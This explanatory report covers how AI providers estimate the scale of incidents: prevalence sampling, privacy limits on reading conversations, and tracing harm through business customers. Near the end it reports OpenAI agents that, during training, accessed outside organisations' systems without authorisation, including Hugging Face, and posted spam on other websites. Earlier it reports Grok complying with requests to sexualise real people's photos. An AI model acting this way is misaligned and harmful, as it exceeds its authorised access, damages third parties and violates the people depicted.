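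A language model then labels the selected items according to a written policy, and the system reweights the results. Before Pinterest uses a new measure, it compares the model's labels with the majority vote of three human reviewers. Once the measure is in use, people check a random part of the sample every day. When the estimate changes suddenly, specialists also examine the items that influence it most.

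The system has run for more than a year and produces 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day in each of three policy areas that the paper describes. Labels cost about 95% less than human review and arrive in less than 24 hours instead of days to weeks. Choosing items by risk score as well as views made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample.

Letting the risk score influence the selection too strongly makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, using the score itself gave a 95% range about 46% narrower than using only views. Using the score's fourth power made the range 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, because a few items with extreme weights dominated the result. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk score much less accurate, the range widened by 63% but the estimates remained almost unbiased. That low bias is useful in an incident, where a risk score designed for older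 problems may be poor at finding a new fault.

Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected share, but applies the correction for classifier error once the false-flag rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. In the invented incident, the false-flag rate is a third of the measured prevalence (0.1% against 0.3%), so the provider would need the correction under Pinterest's rule too.

The method is less suited to an incident because it requires preparation. Pinterest has a written policy, a tested prompt and a set of expert labels before it starts measuring, but a provider facing a new fault has to produce all three in the first hours. Outsiders also can't check Pinterest's results, because the company keeps the actual prevalence of sensitive content confidential.

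### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania. With roughly 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that 0.15% show explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. Some users belong to more than one of these groups, so adding the percentages would overcount the people affected.

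OpenAI based the estimates on real traffic, which it classified using detailed written guides to the signs of distress. Outside experts reviewed the definitions. However, the announcement doesn't give the sample size, the sensitivity or specificity of the classification, or a range for the estimates. OpenAI calls the analysis "initial" and warns that the figures may change materially as its methods improve.

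It also explains in a footnote that detecting a useful share of such conversations means accepting some false positives. The rarer the signs are, the larger the share of flags that are false. If the signs appeared in 0.01% of messages, the classifier from the invented incident would produce about 12 false flags for every correct one. OpenAI may use a better classifier or have people check the flags, but without knowing its error rates, nobody outside the company can judge how far off the 0.01% might be.

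The percentages for users and for messages do not always measure the same thing either. Gizmodo converted the share of messages about suicide into nine million messages a week, and the press converted the 0.15% of users into 1.2 million people. Dividing those messages among those users would be wrong, because the user figure covers only explicit indicators, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

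For an incident, the more important number would be how often the model responded badly. OpenAI reported that undesired responses in these areas had become 65–80% less common, but it did not publish the rate before or after the change. Results from its deliberately hard tests are no substitute for those rates. Futurism's *By the Numbers* cites Wired's criticism that OpenAI was relying on its own benchmarks. Platformer welcomed the publication but hoped for new data within six months or a year to show whether the harms had become less common.

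OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published four months later, gives a new total of more than 900 million weekly users but no new prevalence figures. Independent researchers have since published two related estimates.

McBain, Zhang and colleagues classified 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (2026). They found that 0.21% were about mental health under a narrow definition, which required a real person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem. The share was 23 times as high, at 4.90%, when they included any conversation that touched on the subject. They suggest that differences in definition may explain why published estimates vary so much.

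Their broad estimate also illustrates the problem with specificity. Their 95% interval of 4.84% to 4.95% covers only sampling error. In a test on 370 conversations, their classifier had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95%. With those values, the correction turns 4.90% into a number slightly below zero, though the reviewers' yes-or-no label in the test may not match the broad definition exactly. The true share is obviously not zero, but a specificity measured on so few conversations is far too uncertain to support such a narrow interval.

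*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of the health records of 215,712 patients at a US medical centre. The notes of 28 patients, or 0.013%, described chatbot use that made psychosis worse. The paper says that this "converges" with OpenAI's figures, but the similarity to OpenAI's 0.01% means little, because the paper's figure is a share of patients over more than three years and OpenAI's is a share of messages. Doctors may also not have asked about chatbots or written down the answer. OpenAI's figures do not address whether the model caused anyone's distress.

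### Counting Grok's images from outside

An outsider can estimate how common a failure is if the outputs are public. xAI's chatbot, Grok, has an account on the social network X, where users can ask it to alter photos. In late December 2025, many began asking it to undress real people or put them in bikinis, and the account posted the results publicly.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the about 4.6 million that Grok had posted over 11 days. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) reports that CCDH used AI-assisted classification and manual review. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, CCDH classified 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised, which gives an estimated total of 3,002,712. CCDH also found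 101 sexualised images in the sample that appeared to show children, which gives an estimated total of 23,338.

Sampling error alone gives these totals a 95% range of about 2.97 to 3.03 million for all sexualised images, and roughly 19,000 to 28,000 for those of children. Classifier error matters more for the smaller total. If the process wrongly flagged one image in a thousand as a sexualised image of a child, about 20 of the 101 would be false positives, although the manual review should have caught some of these.

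The definition probably matters more than either kind of error. Conger, Freedman and Thompson explain in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) that CCDH counted images of people in sexual positions, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Their own estimate for the New York Times counted only images of women. Several other counts had appeared while the incident was still under way, including those in AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) and Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Indicator reported a much lower count by the detection company Copyleaks.

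| Who counted | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000, December 29 – January 8 | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65%, or about 3 million |
| New York Times | 525,000 images, January 1–7 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million posted in nine days |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000, published January 5 | People in minimal attire | 53% |
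| Genevieve Oh, a researcher cited by Bloomberg | Images posted during 24 hours, published January 7 | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour |
| Copyleaks | An "observed image stream" on December 31 | Non-consensual sexualised images | About one a minute |

Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that CCDH's total works out at 190 images a minute. The rate was about 112 for Oh and one for Copyleaks. The three counts cover different periods and use different definitions, and Copyleaks may have seen only a small part of what Grok posted. Its figure would have been badly misleading as an estimate of the total.

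CCDH published its results on January 22, two weeks after X first restricted the feature and too late to inform that decision. AI Forensics had published a percentage on January 5, five days after the surge began, which made its rougher figure more useful for the decision.

The estimate of 3 million counts images, not victims. One woman may appear in dozens of them, and some may show people who agreed to the changes or who do not exist. CCDH did not examine the original photos or the requests, or determine whether anyone had consented, according to a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. MLex's headline nevertheless calls all of the images "deepfakes". On the other hand, the estimate leaves out images that users made privately in Grok's app or on its website, where X's restrictions did not apply.

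A more detailed study, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, November 2026), collected about two million public conversations with Grok between February 19 and March 27 and analysed 50,041 in which Grok had produced an image. A language model flagged 2,643 in which a user had explicitly asked for sexualised imagery of a real person and Grok had complied. One of the researchers read all the flagged conversations and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of those analysed. Leaving out 57 in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture lowers the rate to 2.94%.

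The 65% and 3% figures are not directly comparable. The study took place after X had introduced its restrictions, counted conversations rather than images, and used a much narrower definition. According to the study, it is unclear whether the prevalence rose or fell.

False flags made up 42% of all flags, and checking every flag removed most of them. The number of missed cases is much less certain. The researchers tested the classifier by labelling 100 conversations it had flagged and 100 it had not, and concluded that missed cases were probably few. But the classifier had left 47,398 conversations unflagged. Even if all 100 of the unflagged conversations they checked had been harmless, the upper limit under the rule of three would be about 1,400 missed cases, almost as many as the researchers confirmed.

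The study traced the 1,526 confirmed cases to requests from only 839 users, nine of whom accounted for a fifth of the cases. About 81% of the people targeted appeared to be women or girls. The classifier labelled 22.7% of the targets as private individuals, but it assigned the correct public role only 52% of the time, so that figure is much less reliable than the overall rate.

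## How privacy rules limit the estimate

The figure of 15,000 wrong answers in the invented incident covers only the 6 million conversations the provider is allowed to examine. Privacy rules can require a provider to delete a conversation or never store it. They can also limit what staff may do with stored conversations and stop the provider from releasing results that would identify someone. A provider cannot recover text it never stored, but it can prepare before an incident for the limits on reading conversations and releasing results.

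### Text that no longer exists

How long the text of a conversation survives depends on the product, the model and the contract. The table gives the terms in OpenAI's developer documentation and in Anthropic's *API and data retention*, together with OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT. (An API is the interface through which businesses connect their own software to a model.)

| Service | How long the provider keeps the text |
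|---|---|
| ChatGPT, consumer plans | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days |
| OpenAI's API, standard terms | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI's API, zero data retention | No storage, except of images that may show child sexual abuse |
| Anthropic's API, most models | No storage by default |
| Anthropic's API, most capable models | 30 days |
| The same models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud | 30 days, in the cloud company's systems |

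These terms change, so a provider needs a record of which terms applied to which customer during the exposure window. Anthropic introduced the 30-day rule for its most capable models on June 9, 2026, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. An older Anthropic help page, *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, gives deletion within 30 days as the standard for the whole API.

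Keeping conversations for thirty days is enough for an incident noticed within 48 hours, but not for one that takes much longer to notice. Anthropic's 2025 routing error ran for 30 days before the first fix, so a 30-day deletion schedule would have started erasing the earliest conversations just as the fix went out. It is safer to suspend deletion as soon as anyone suspects a fault. OpenAI's terms allow longer storage where it is "reasonably necessary to protect our services or any third party from harm", which seems to cover a case where a child took a wrong dose.

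Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers under zero data retention agreements. But those classifiers are designed to detect misuse, so they would probably not flag a conversation in which a parent asks about fever syrup.

While the update is still live, the provider could have software check each new answer to business customers and store only the result. OpenAI's safety systems already evaluate individual requests under zero data retention, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). If the contracts allow a similar check for wrong doses, an hour of checking would cover about 83,000 of these conversations, four times as many as the sample from the provider's own apps. That would give a first estimate of the fault rate among the 4 million. The provider should not leave a dangerous model running to measure the fault rate, but it can start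 the check while it decides whether to withdraw the update.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT's logs

On May 13, 2025, a US federal court ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data", including chats that users had deleted. The New York Times and other news publishers had asked for the order in a copyright lawsuit. According to OpenAI's objection (OpenAI, 2025), the publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to obtain their articles were more likely to delete those conversations. OpenAI replied that there was no evidence for this and that the publishers could draw a sample from the tens of billions of conversations it already held. It also objected that the order overrode its users' choices and would take months of engineering.

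The same disagreement could arise in a safety incident. Suppose users had deleted 5% of conversations before anyone could sample them, and wrong doses appeared in 0.75% of the deleted conversations but only 0.25% of the rest. The true rate would be 0.275%, so a sample of the remaining conversations would understate the total by about 9%, much less than the sampling error in the invented incident. But nearly 14% of the wrong answers would have been in deleted conversations, and the provider could not use its logs to find the parents who received them. OpenAI's argument for sampling is therefore strong if the aim is to estimate a total, but the need to reach each person would strengthen the argument for keeping everything.

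OpenAI's duty to keep new data under a court order ended on September 26, 2025, according to an update to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). The order had not applied to customers with zero data retention. On January 5, 2026, a judge upheld orders that OpenAI hand over 20 million de-identified conversations, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that the magistrate had "adequately balanced ChatGPT users' privacy interests against the relevance of the documents".

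Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, drew the opposite lesson in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, saying that a company that cares about privacy should not keep data longer than it needs to. A provider that stores every conversation in case of an incident also creates an archive that courts can demand or thieves can steal.

### Text that staff may read only for set purposes

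OpenAI still holds some user data from April to September 2025, but only a small legal and security team can access it, and only to meet legal obligations. If chats in that data contained wrong doses of medicine, the company could not use them to count the cases.

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may use personal data only for the purposes it collected them for, or for compatible ones (*purpose limitation*). It may also use no more data than the purpose requires (*data minimisation*). The GDPR gives extra protection to information about health.

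The GDPR treats statistics as a compatible purpose if suitable safeguards are in place, so a provider has a reasonable case for sampling conversations to estimate a fault rate. However, one of the regulation's explanatory recitals describes statistics as aggregate results that are not used to make decisions about a particular person. Looking up the father to warn him would therefore need a separate justification, which may be protecting somebody's vital interests. For health data, that justification applies only if the person concerned is physically or legally unable to consent, as a small child is. A provider should get legal advice on this before an incident, because it will have little time during one.

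Minimisation also affects how the provider organises the work: pharmacists should read only the flagged conversations, after software has removed the names.

For business customers, the provider is usually a *processor*, a company that handles data for another organisation and must follow its instructions. Anthropic describes itself this way for its API. The contract therefore determines what the provider may do with a pharmacy chain's logs, and the published terms mostly concern misuse. Under one of OpenAI's options, for example, staff may review content that classifiers have flagged as a possible violation of its policies. If a model tells an innocent parent the wrong dose, that is not clearly such a violation. A contract clause covering faults in the model itself would fill this gap.

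### How Clio counts without showing conversations

If staff may not read conversations freely, software can read them and report only totals. Anthropic's Clio was an early system of this kind for chatbots. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, for example as "asks how much fever medicine to give a child", and leaves out names and other private details.
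2. The system converts the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and uses these to group similar conversations.
3. It drops any group with too few accounts or too few conversations.
4. A language model writes a title and a short description for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information. Staff see only the remaining descriptions and totals.

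In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so analysing all 6 million in the invented incident would cost about $2,900 at the same rate.

Anthropic has used Clio to look for unexpected problems after launching new features. In the invented incident, Clio could quickly show how many conversations concern children's medicine. Counting wrong doses is harder, because Clio groups conversations by what people asked about, not by whether the answers were correct. The provider could add a question about correctness to the first step, but the model would then be acting as a classifier. An error rate of 6% is acceptable for ranking topics, but wrong doses are so rare that the errors could easily outnumber them.

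Dropping small groups can hide the most dangerous cases. If a dozen parents received tenfold overdoses, their conversations might form a group below the minimum size and be left out of the results. The published analysis also excluded business customers, whose 4 million conversations are the ones the provider knows least about.

The privacy protections in Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, have no mathematical guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) found that systems of this kind can leak personal details. It also reports that outside auditors hired by Anthropic could not identify any Clio users, but argues that the audit assumed too weak an attacker.

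### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* provides a guarantee that does not depend on how well a language model removes names. The system adds random noise to each result, so that the result would be almost as likely if any one person's data were missing. For every possible set of results, the rule is

**P(result with the person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without them) + δ**

and it must also hold with the two datasets swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller value protects people better. The term δ (delta) allows for a very small probability of exceeding the main limit, and for a simple count it can be zero.

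Suppose that each person adds at most one to a count. The standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off equally on both sides. The probability that the noise is larger than *t* in either direction is e^(−εt). Setting this to 5% gives

**t = ln 20 / ε ≈ 3 / ε**

With an ε of 0.1, 95% of the noise lies within about ±30. Noise in that range would change a count of 15,000 wrong answers by at most 0.2%, far less than the sampling error. But a pharmacy with 8 cases could appear to have anywhere from −22 to 38, and more than a fifth of pharmacies with no cases would appear to have 8 or more.

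| ε | How much more likely one person can make a result | 95% of the noise | A customer with 8 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | ±30 | −22 to 38 |
| 1 | 2.7 times | ±3 | 5 to 11 |
| 10 | 22,000 times | Less than ±1 | 8, in nearly every release |

The choice of ε therefore determines whether the provider can see which customers have a problem. Three practical details can also make the noise much larger than ±30.

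A parent who asked three times could add three to the count, so the provider has to either count each person once or add three times as much noise.

The ±30 applies to a count over all 6 million conversations. If the provider added the same noise to a count from its sample of 20,000 and then multiplied by 300, the noise would grow to ±9,000. The provider can add much less noise to the sample count if it keeps secret whose conversations are in the sample, because sampling already protects most people.

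Repeated releases weaken the protection because their ε values add up. A new figure every six hours for two days makes eight releases. Keeping the total ε at 0.1 would limit each release to 0.0125, with noise of about ±240. That is tolerable for the overall count, but not for counts by region or medicine.

### What private summaries lose

Google's Urania (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies differential privacy to a system like Clio. It adds noise when it forms groups of conversations and counts their members. A language model then picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. A model writes each group's description from the most common keywords, without seeing any conversation.

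Liu and colleagues compared Urania's results with those of a simplified copy of Clio. Urania captured 91% of the copy's topics with no noise, 72% at the weakest privacy setting tested and 8% at the strictest, where the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strictest setting had a total ε of at least 4, which is 40 times the 0.1 in the invented example. Yet a language model rated Urania's summaries above the copy's in 62–70% of comparisons. An analyst could therefore read a well-written summary without realising that most topics were missing.

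Urania also protects each conversation rather than each person, so someone with many conversations has weaker protection. An incident requires updating the results as new conversations arrive, which Liu and colleagues describe as an open problem. Google nevertheless uses the method on real image-generation prompts, according to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026).

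A newer system, *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), does better than Urania when analysts know their questions in advance. It turns the questions into the columns of a table, sorts each conversation into categories, and releases an artificial table with similar statistics. On a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, with ε at 1, the table gave correct answers to 63% of factual questions, compared with 6% for Urania's summaries. Chen, Ni and colleagues note that SHIP was designed for this task and Urania was not. SHIP's accuracy was 59% at an ε of 10, which adds less noise, so noise was not the main cause of its errors.

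Rare categories can still be left out, because the system reports a category it has found in the data only if its noisy count exceeds a threshold. SHIP partly makes up for this by having a language model suggest other plausible categories. In an incident, the provider can list the medicines and types of dosing error itself. A noisy count for each item would be more useful than a general summary of what people talked about.

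### Warning people whom nobody may identify

An estimate can count the people harmed without identifying them, but a warning has to reach particular people. Under differential privacy, the result has to look almost the same whether or not any one person's conversation is in the data, so nobody can tell from it who needs a warning. Better statistics cannot change this, so warnings have to go out by a separate route, preferably one that does not require staff to learn who receives them.

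For people who use the provider's own apps, a notice inside the app comes closest to this. Software that flags a conversation can attach a correction to it without an employee seeing either. At the hypothetical classifier's error rates, about 18,000 conversations would get the notice. About 12,000 of these would contain a wrong dose, and another 3,000 that contain one would get no notice. If the provider instead put a notice in all 300,000 conversations that mention a child and a medicine, it would miss only about 600 with a wrong dose, but roughly 20 out of 21 notices would be unnecessary. The wider notice seems better in the first hours, because a parent who gets an unnecessary warning only has to check the bottle.

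Parents who don't open the app before the next dose may miss the notice, and those who have deleted the conversation will miss it. On a shared account, the notice could reveal one person's health question to another. A neutral request to reopen an earlier conversation would reduce that risk, though it may sound less urgent.

For the 4 million conversations that came through business customers, the provider could send its classifier to the customers and ask them to run it on their own logs. A pharmacy chain that found 8 cases could warn the 8 parents itself and report only the number. Two recent systems have much of the necessary structure:

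- Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes logs that stay in the customer's cloud storage under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses them and sends any alerts to the customer, whose own staff investigate. The company announced the system on September 1, 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.
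- OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, announced two weeks earlier, also lets customers keep the logs. OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer receives the full details.

Both companies built these systems to detect misuse, so a search for wrong doses would need a new classifier and probably new permissions. A customer that keeps no logs has nothing to search. If each of 1,000 customers added its own noise with an ε of 0.1, the noise in the combined total would be about ±880 instead of ±30. Cryptography can avoid this extra noise by combining the counts without revealing individual ones. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes a method that reveals only totals to Google.

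Emergency access is the most direct route and sometimes the only one, such as when pharmacists have to confirm that a flagged answer is wrong. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a working version. By default, no employee can read the conversations that Anthropic keeps under its 30-day rule. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records every access. For a fault in the model, the provider would have to define the trigger in advance and open only the conversations it needs. The log makes abuse easier to discover but doesn't prevent it, so someone outside the team should check the log.

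Analysis inside secure hardware gives totals the strongest protection but is the least useful for issuing a warning. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's system, which uses processors that keep data hidden even from the company running them. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) explains how Google applies it to a voice-recording app. The phone encrypts each transcript, and only publicly listed software on the secure processors can decrypt it. A small language model then sorts the transcripts into categories, and Google receives only noisy totals, with an ε of 1 for each user.

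Developers can change the question often, which would help them investigate a new fault. But the system includes only people who have agreed to share their data, and they may not be typical of all users. Lagzdin and Ramage note that even a question designed to single out one user would not reveal that person's answer. This protects the father from a curious employee but also prevents a doctor from finding him. Secure hardware could in principle send a warning to his phone, but Google's system releases only totals.

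## Tracing harm through customers to third parties

The provider in the invented incident still has no estimate of the number of wrong answers in the 4 million conversations that came through business customers. The quickest way to get one is to assume the fault was as common there as in the provider's own apps. At that rate, 0.25%, the 4 million conversations would contain 10,000 wrong answers.

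But suppose one customer is a pharmacy chain with 100,000 conversations, 5% of which contained a wrong dose. That makes 5,000 wrong answers. If the 0.25% rate holds for the other 3.9 million conversations, they add 9,750, for a total of 14,750. Extrapolation would have missed about a third of these. It would also have estimated only 250 wrong answers for the pharmacy, a twentieth of the true number, so the provider would have had no reason to call the pharmacy first.

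The margin of error accounts only for random sampling error within the 6 million readable conversations, so it doesn't reveal any difference between those conversations and the ones nobody sampled. Scaled down to 4 million conversations, the sampling range from the provider's own apps is about 6,200 to 13,800, and the true total is above that range.

### Why one customer can have twenty times the rate

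In the sample from the provider's own apps, 4.8% of conversations that mentioned a child and a medicine contained a wrong dose, compared with about one in 10,000 of the others. A rate of 5% is therefore unsurprising for a help chat in which nearly every question is about children's medicine.

How a customer has built its product can also make a fault more or less common, because businesses usually give the model standing instructions and often documents to draw on. A pharmacy whose software checks every dose against an official table may have passed on no wrong answers.

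For each customer, the number of wrong answers is

**conversations × share about children's medicine × share of those with a wrong dose**

The provider knows the number of conversations from its logs and can use 4.8% as a starting value for the last term. Extrapolation goes wrong in the middle term because it assumes that customers' users ask about children's medicine as often as everyone else. The 4 million conversations would contain about 400 wrong answers if none were about children's medicine and about 192,000 if all were. A few phone calls to customers could narrow that range, while another week of reading conversations from the provider's own apps would not.

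### Contacting the riskiest customers first

A large provider may have many thousands of business customers and cannot call them all on the same day, so it can rank them by volume and by how risky their use of the model is. The table applies the formula to four invented customers, using 4.8% for conversations about children's medicine and one in 10,000 for the rest.

| Invented customer | Conversations | Guessed share about children's medicine | Expected wrong answers |
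|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy chain | 100,000 | 100% | 4,800 |
| Parenting app | 300,000 | 20% | 2,900 |
| Office software | 2,000,000 | 0.5% | 680 |
| Law firm | 50,000 | 0% | 5 |

A ranking by volume alone would put the office software first and the pharmacy third. The provider can guess the shares from the contract, the customer's website or the salesperson who handles the account. The guesses don't need to be accurate, since they only determine the order of the calls. The provider should move a customer up the list if one answer can reach several patients, as in a hospital, or if the customer's users are unlikely to check what the model tells them.

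Each customer then runs the same query on its own records, which the provider has to write once and send to everyone. If one company counts users who asked about a dose and another counts wrong answers, nobody can add up the results. A usable query would specify or ask for:

- the model version and the exposure window, in a single time zone;
- the classifier and the written definition of a wrong dose;
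- the number of conversations searched, flagged and confirmed by a pharmacist;
- the number of different end users behind the confirmed cases, and how many of them the customer has warned;
- any complaints or reports of illness;
- whether the customer passes the model's answers on to other companies.

When a customer keeps no logs, the provider can ask for its standing instructions and documents, ask the faulty model typical questions in the same setup, and have pharmacists mark the answers. Multiplying the error rate by the number of relevant requests gives a rough count of wrong answers, but the customer still won't know which parents to warn.

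Because the provider called the riskiest customers first, the rate in the first replies will be far above the average. Applying the pharmacy's 5% to all 4 million conversations would give 200,000 wrong answers, a much larger error than the original extrapolation. Until a customer replies, its expected number from the ranking is a better placeholder than either zero or the average of those who have replied. Sending the query to a random selection of low-risk customers straight away also helps, because it can reveal risks the ranking missed, such as a popular feature for school nurses in the office software.

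The pharmacy may be the first place where anyone can measure how many children were harmed. It should warn all the parents who received a wrong dose, and it can ask a random 200 of them whether they gave it and how the child is. Suppose each of the 5,000 wrong answers went to a different parent, all 200 reply, and three report an illness. That is 1.5%, or 75 of the 5,000, with a 95% range of roughly 15 to 215. The range is wide, but the provider had no figure for this term before the calls. The estimate does not show whether the syrup caused the illnesses.

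### What recalls of food and medical devices can contribute

Manufacturers face a similar problem when they recall a product, because they sell to wholesalers, shops and hospitals and rarely know who ends up with it. The European Union's general food law of 2002 addresses this by requiring each business to be able to name the businesses that supplied it and the businesses it supplied. Investigators can follow these records from one company to the next, so nobody needs a map of the whole chain. The requirement doesn't cover sales to consumers, so a supermarket does not have to know which family bought the yogurt.

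A *lot code* on the package identifies the batch, which lets a company recall one day's production instead of everything it has sold. A US rule for certain higher-risk foods requires companies to pass lot codes along the supply chain and to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) their records within 24 hours of a request, though the compliance date has been postponed to July 2028. Medical devices carry a *unique device identifier*. One part identifies the manufacturer and model, and another can give the lot, serial number or expiry date. US manufacturers of some implants must also keep track of the patients who have them, and must supply a patient's details within ten working days if the FDA asks where a device is.

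An AI provider could copy most of this. The model version and the time of the answer can serve as a lot code, and each request can have its own serial number. If the pharmacy stores that number with the father's account, it can use a flagged answer to find his phone number in one lookup. The one-step-forward principle also suits products that pass through several companies. If a software firm uses the model in a chat product that it sells to 300 clinics, the provider deals only with the firm, and the firm has to contact the clinics. Under US recall guidelines, businesses that receive a recall notice should similarly pass it on to their own customers where necessary.

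Such records often work less well in practice than in theory. In 2009, the inspector general of the US health department reported that investigators had tried to trace 40 food products and could follow only five through every stage of the supply chain. Digital records can make tracing much faster. In a test by Walmart, staff took almost seven days to trace a package of sliced mangoes to its farm, but only 2.2 seconds once the suppliers had entered their data in a shared system. The 2.2 seconds don't include the work of persuading the suppliers to enter their data, and an AI provider would have to do similar work before an incident.

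Reaching the last person in the chain is harder still. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission said in 2017 that owners had returned, repaired or otherwise corrected about 6% of recalled products already in consumers' hands. Food and devices still carry their codes at that point, so a worried owner can check them. But the father in the invented incident may remember only a number of millilitres, and a clinic's printed leaflet probably won't identify the model and version that generated it.

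A manufacturer has to get a recalled product back, whereas an AI provider can switch off a faulty model version for all customers of its own service at once. A food company can often treat a whole lot as suspect and tell people to throw it away, but in the invented incident the lot is all 48 hours of traffic, and all but a small fraction of the answers are fine.

Providers would find the *effectiveness check* the easiest part of a recall to adopt. In this check, the company confirms that the recipients of a notice received it and acted on it. The FDA's guidelines call for checking all recipients, 10%, 2% or some other share, depending on the danger. Companies also report how many recipients they notified and how many replied. For an AI incident, the same figures would show how much of the estimate comes from customers' own counts and how much is still guesswork.

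### OpenAI's search for organisations its agents had affected

In 2026, OpenAI had to trace effects on third parties on a large scale. During internal training and evaluation, some of its AI *agents*, models that carry out tasks by themselves, had accessed outside organisations' websites and systems without authorisation. Finding the organisations took months, even though OpenAI had its own records of what the agents had done and there was no customer or end user between it and the organisations.

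Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is the best-known of the affected organizations, and it detected the intrusion into its systems itself in mid-July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributes the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system but states that the underlying model was still unknown. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and it connected them with the intrusion the next day. OpenAI told Hugging Face and made its role public on July 21. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that several OpenAI models had been involved.

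For four days, the victim's account of the harm was public, but the company responsible had not recognised its own role. A provider might recognise its role sooner if it compared unexplained incidents elsewhere with its own logs. In the invented incident, the provider would ask poison centres about unusual overdoses before any parent mentioned a chatbot.

Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which by its account took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters flagged the investigation as an attack, so it had to switch to an open-weight model on its own machines. A provider that asks outsiders to search their own records should make sure its filters won't block the search.

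### From one organisation to more than 100

The public count of affected organisations began with Hugging Face. In its August account, OpenAI added an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running on Modal's platform. This adds one organisation if we count only the application's owner or only Modal, and two if we count both.

OpenAI had notified "dozens" of third parties by late September, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). In a September 30 update that Zahn quotes in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, OpenAI put the number at more than 100 as of September 26. That figure was six days old when Reuters published *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) on October 2.

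The increase mainly reflects OpenAI's progress with its search and its letters, and does not mean that the agents reached dozens of new organisations in September. The company is working backward month by month from the Hugging Face incident, so if a month shows no cases, the company may not have searched it yet.

Who gets counted as harmed also depends on how the incident is defined. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the intrusion mainly as a security issue and later as a result of *misalignment*, meaning that the models pursued their tasks in ways their developers did not intend. The wider view includes websites affected by "agent spam", which a count of break-ins would miss. In these cases, agents post material on other people's websites that somebody may have to clean up.

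The search covers about 50 petabytes of records. OpenAI estimates that one person would need about 66 million years to read that much plain text. Zahn reports that the company first runs a broad search, then narrows the results in three passes by AI systems, and finally has human investigators examine each remaining case. The work uses about 7,000 specialised processors and costs more than half a million dollars a day.

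Each automated step can lose genuine cases. If the broad search and the three passes each kept 95% of the genuine cases that reached them, only 81% would reach a human investigator (0.95⁴ = 0.81). The investigators can remove false alarms, but they never see the other 19%. To estimate that loss, somebody has to check a random sample of the records discarded at each step. OpenAI improved its monitoring software using lessons from the Hugging Face incident, so the search is probably better at finding similar behaviour than new kinds of behaviour.

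After a month, OpenAI had found no other compromise on the scale of Hugging Face's, but it expected to find more cases and send more notices.

### What a notice means

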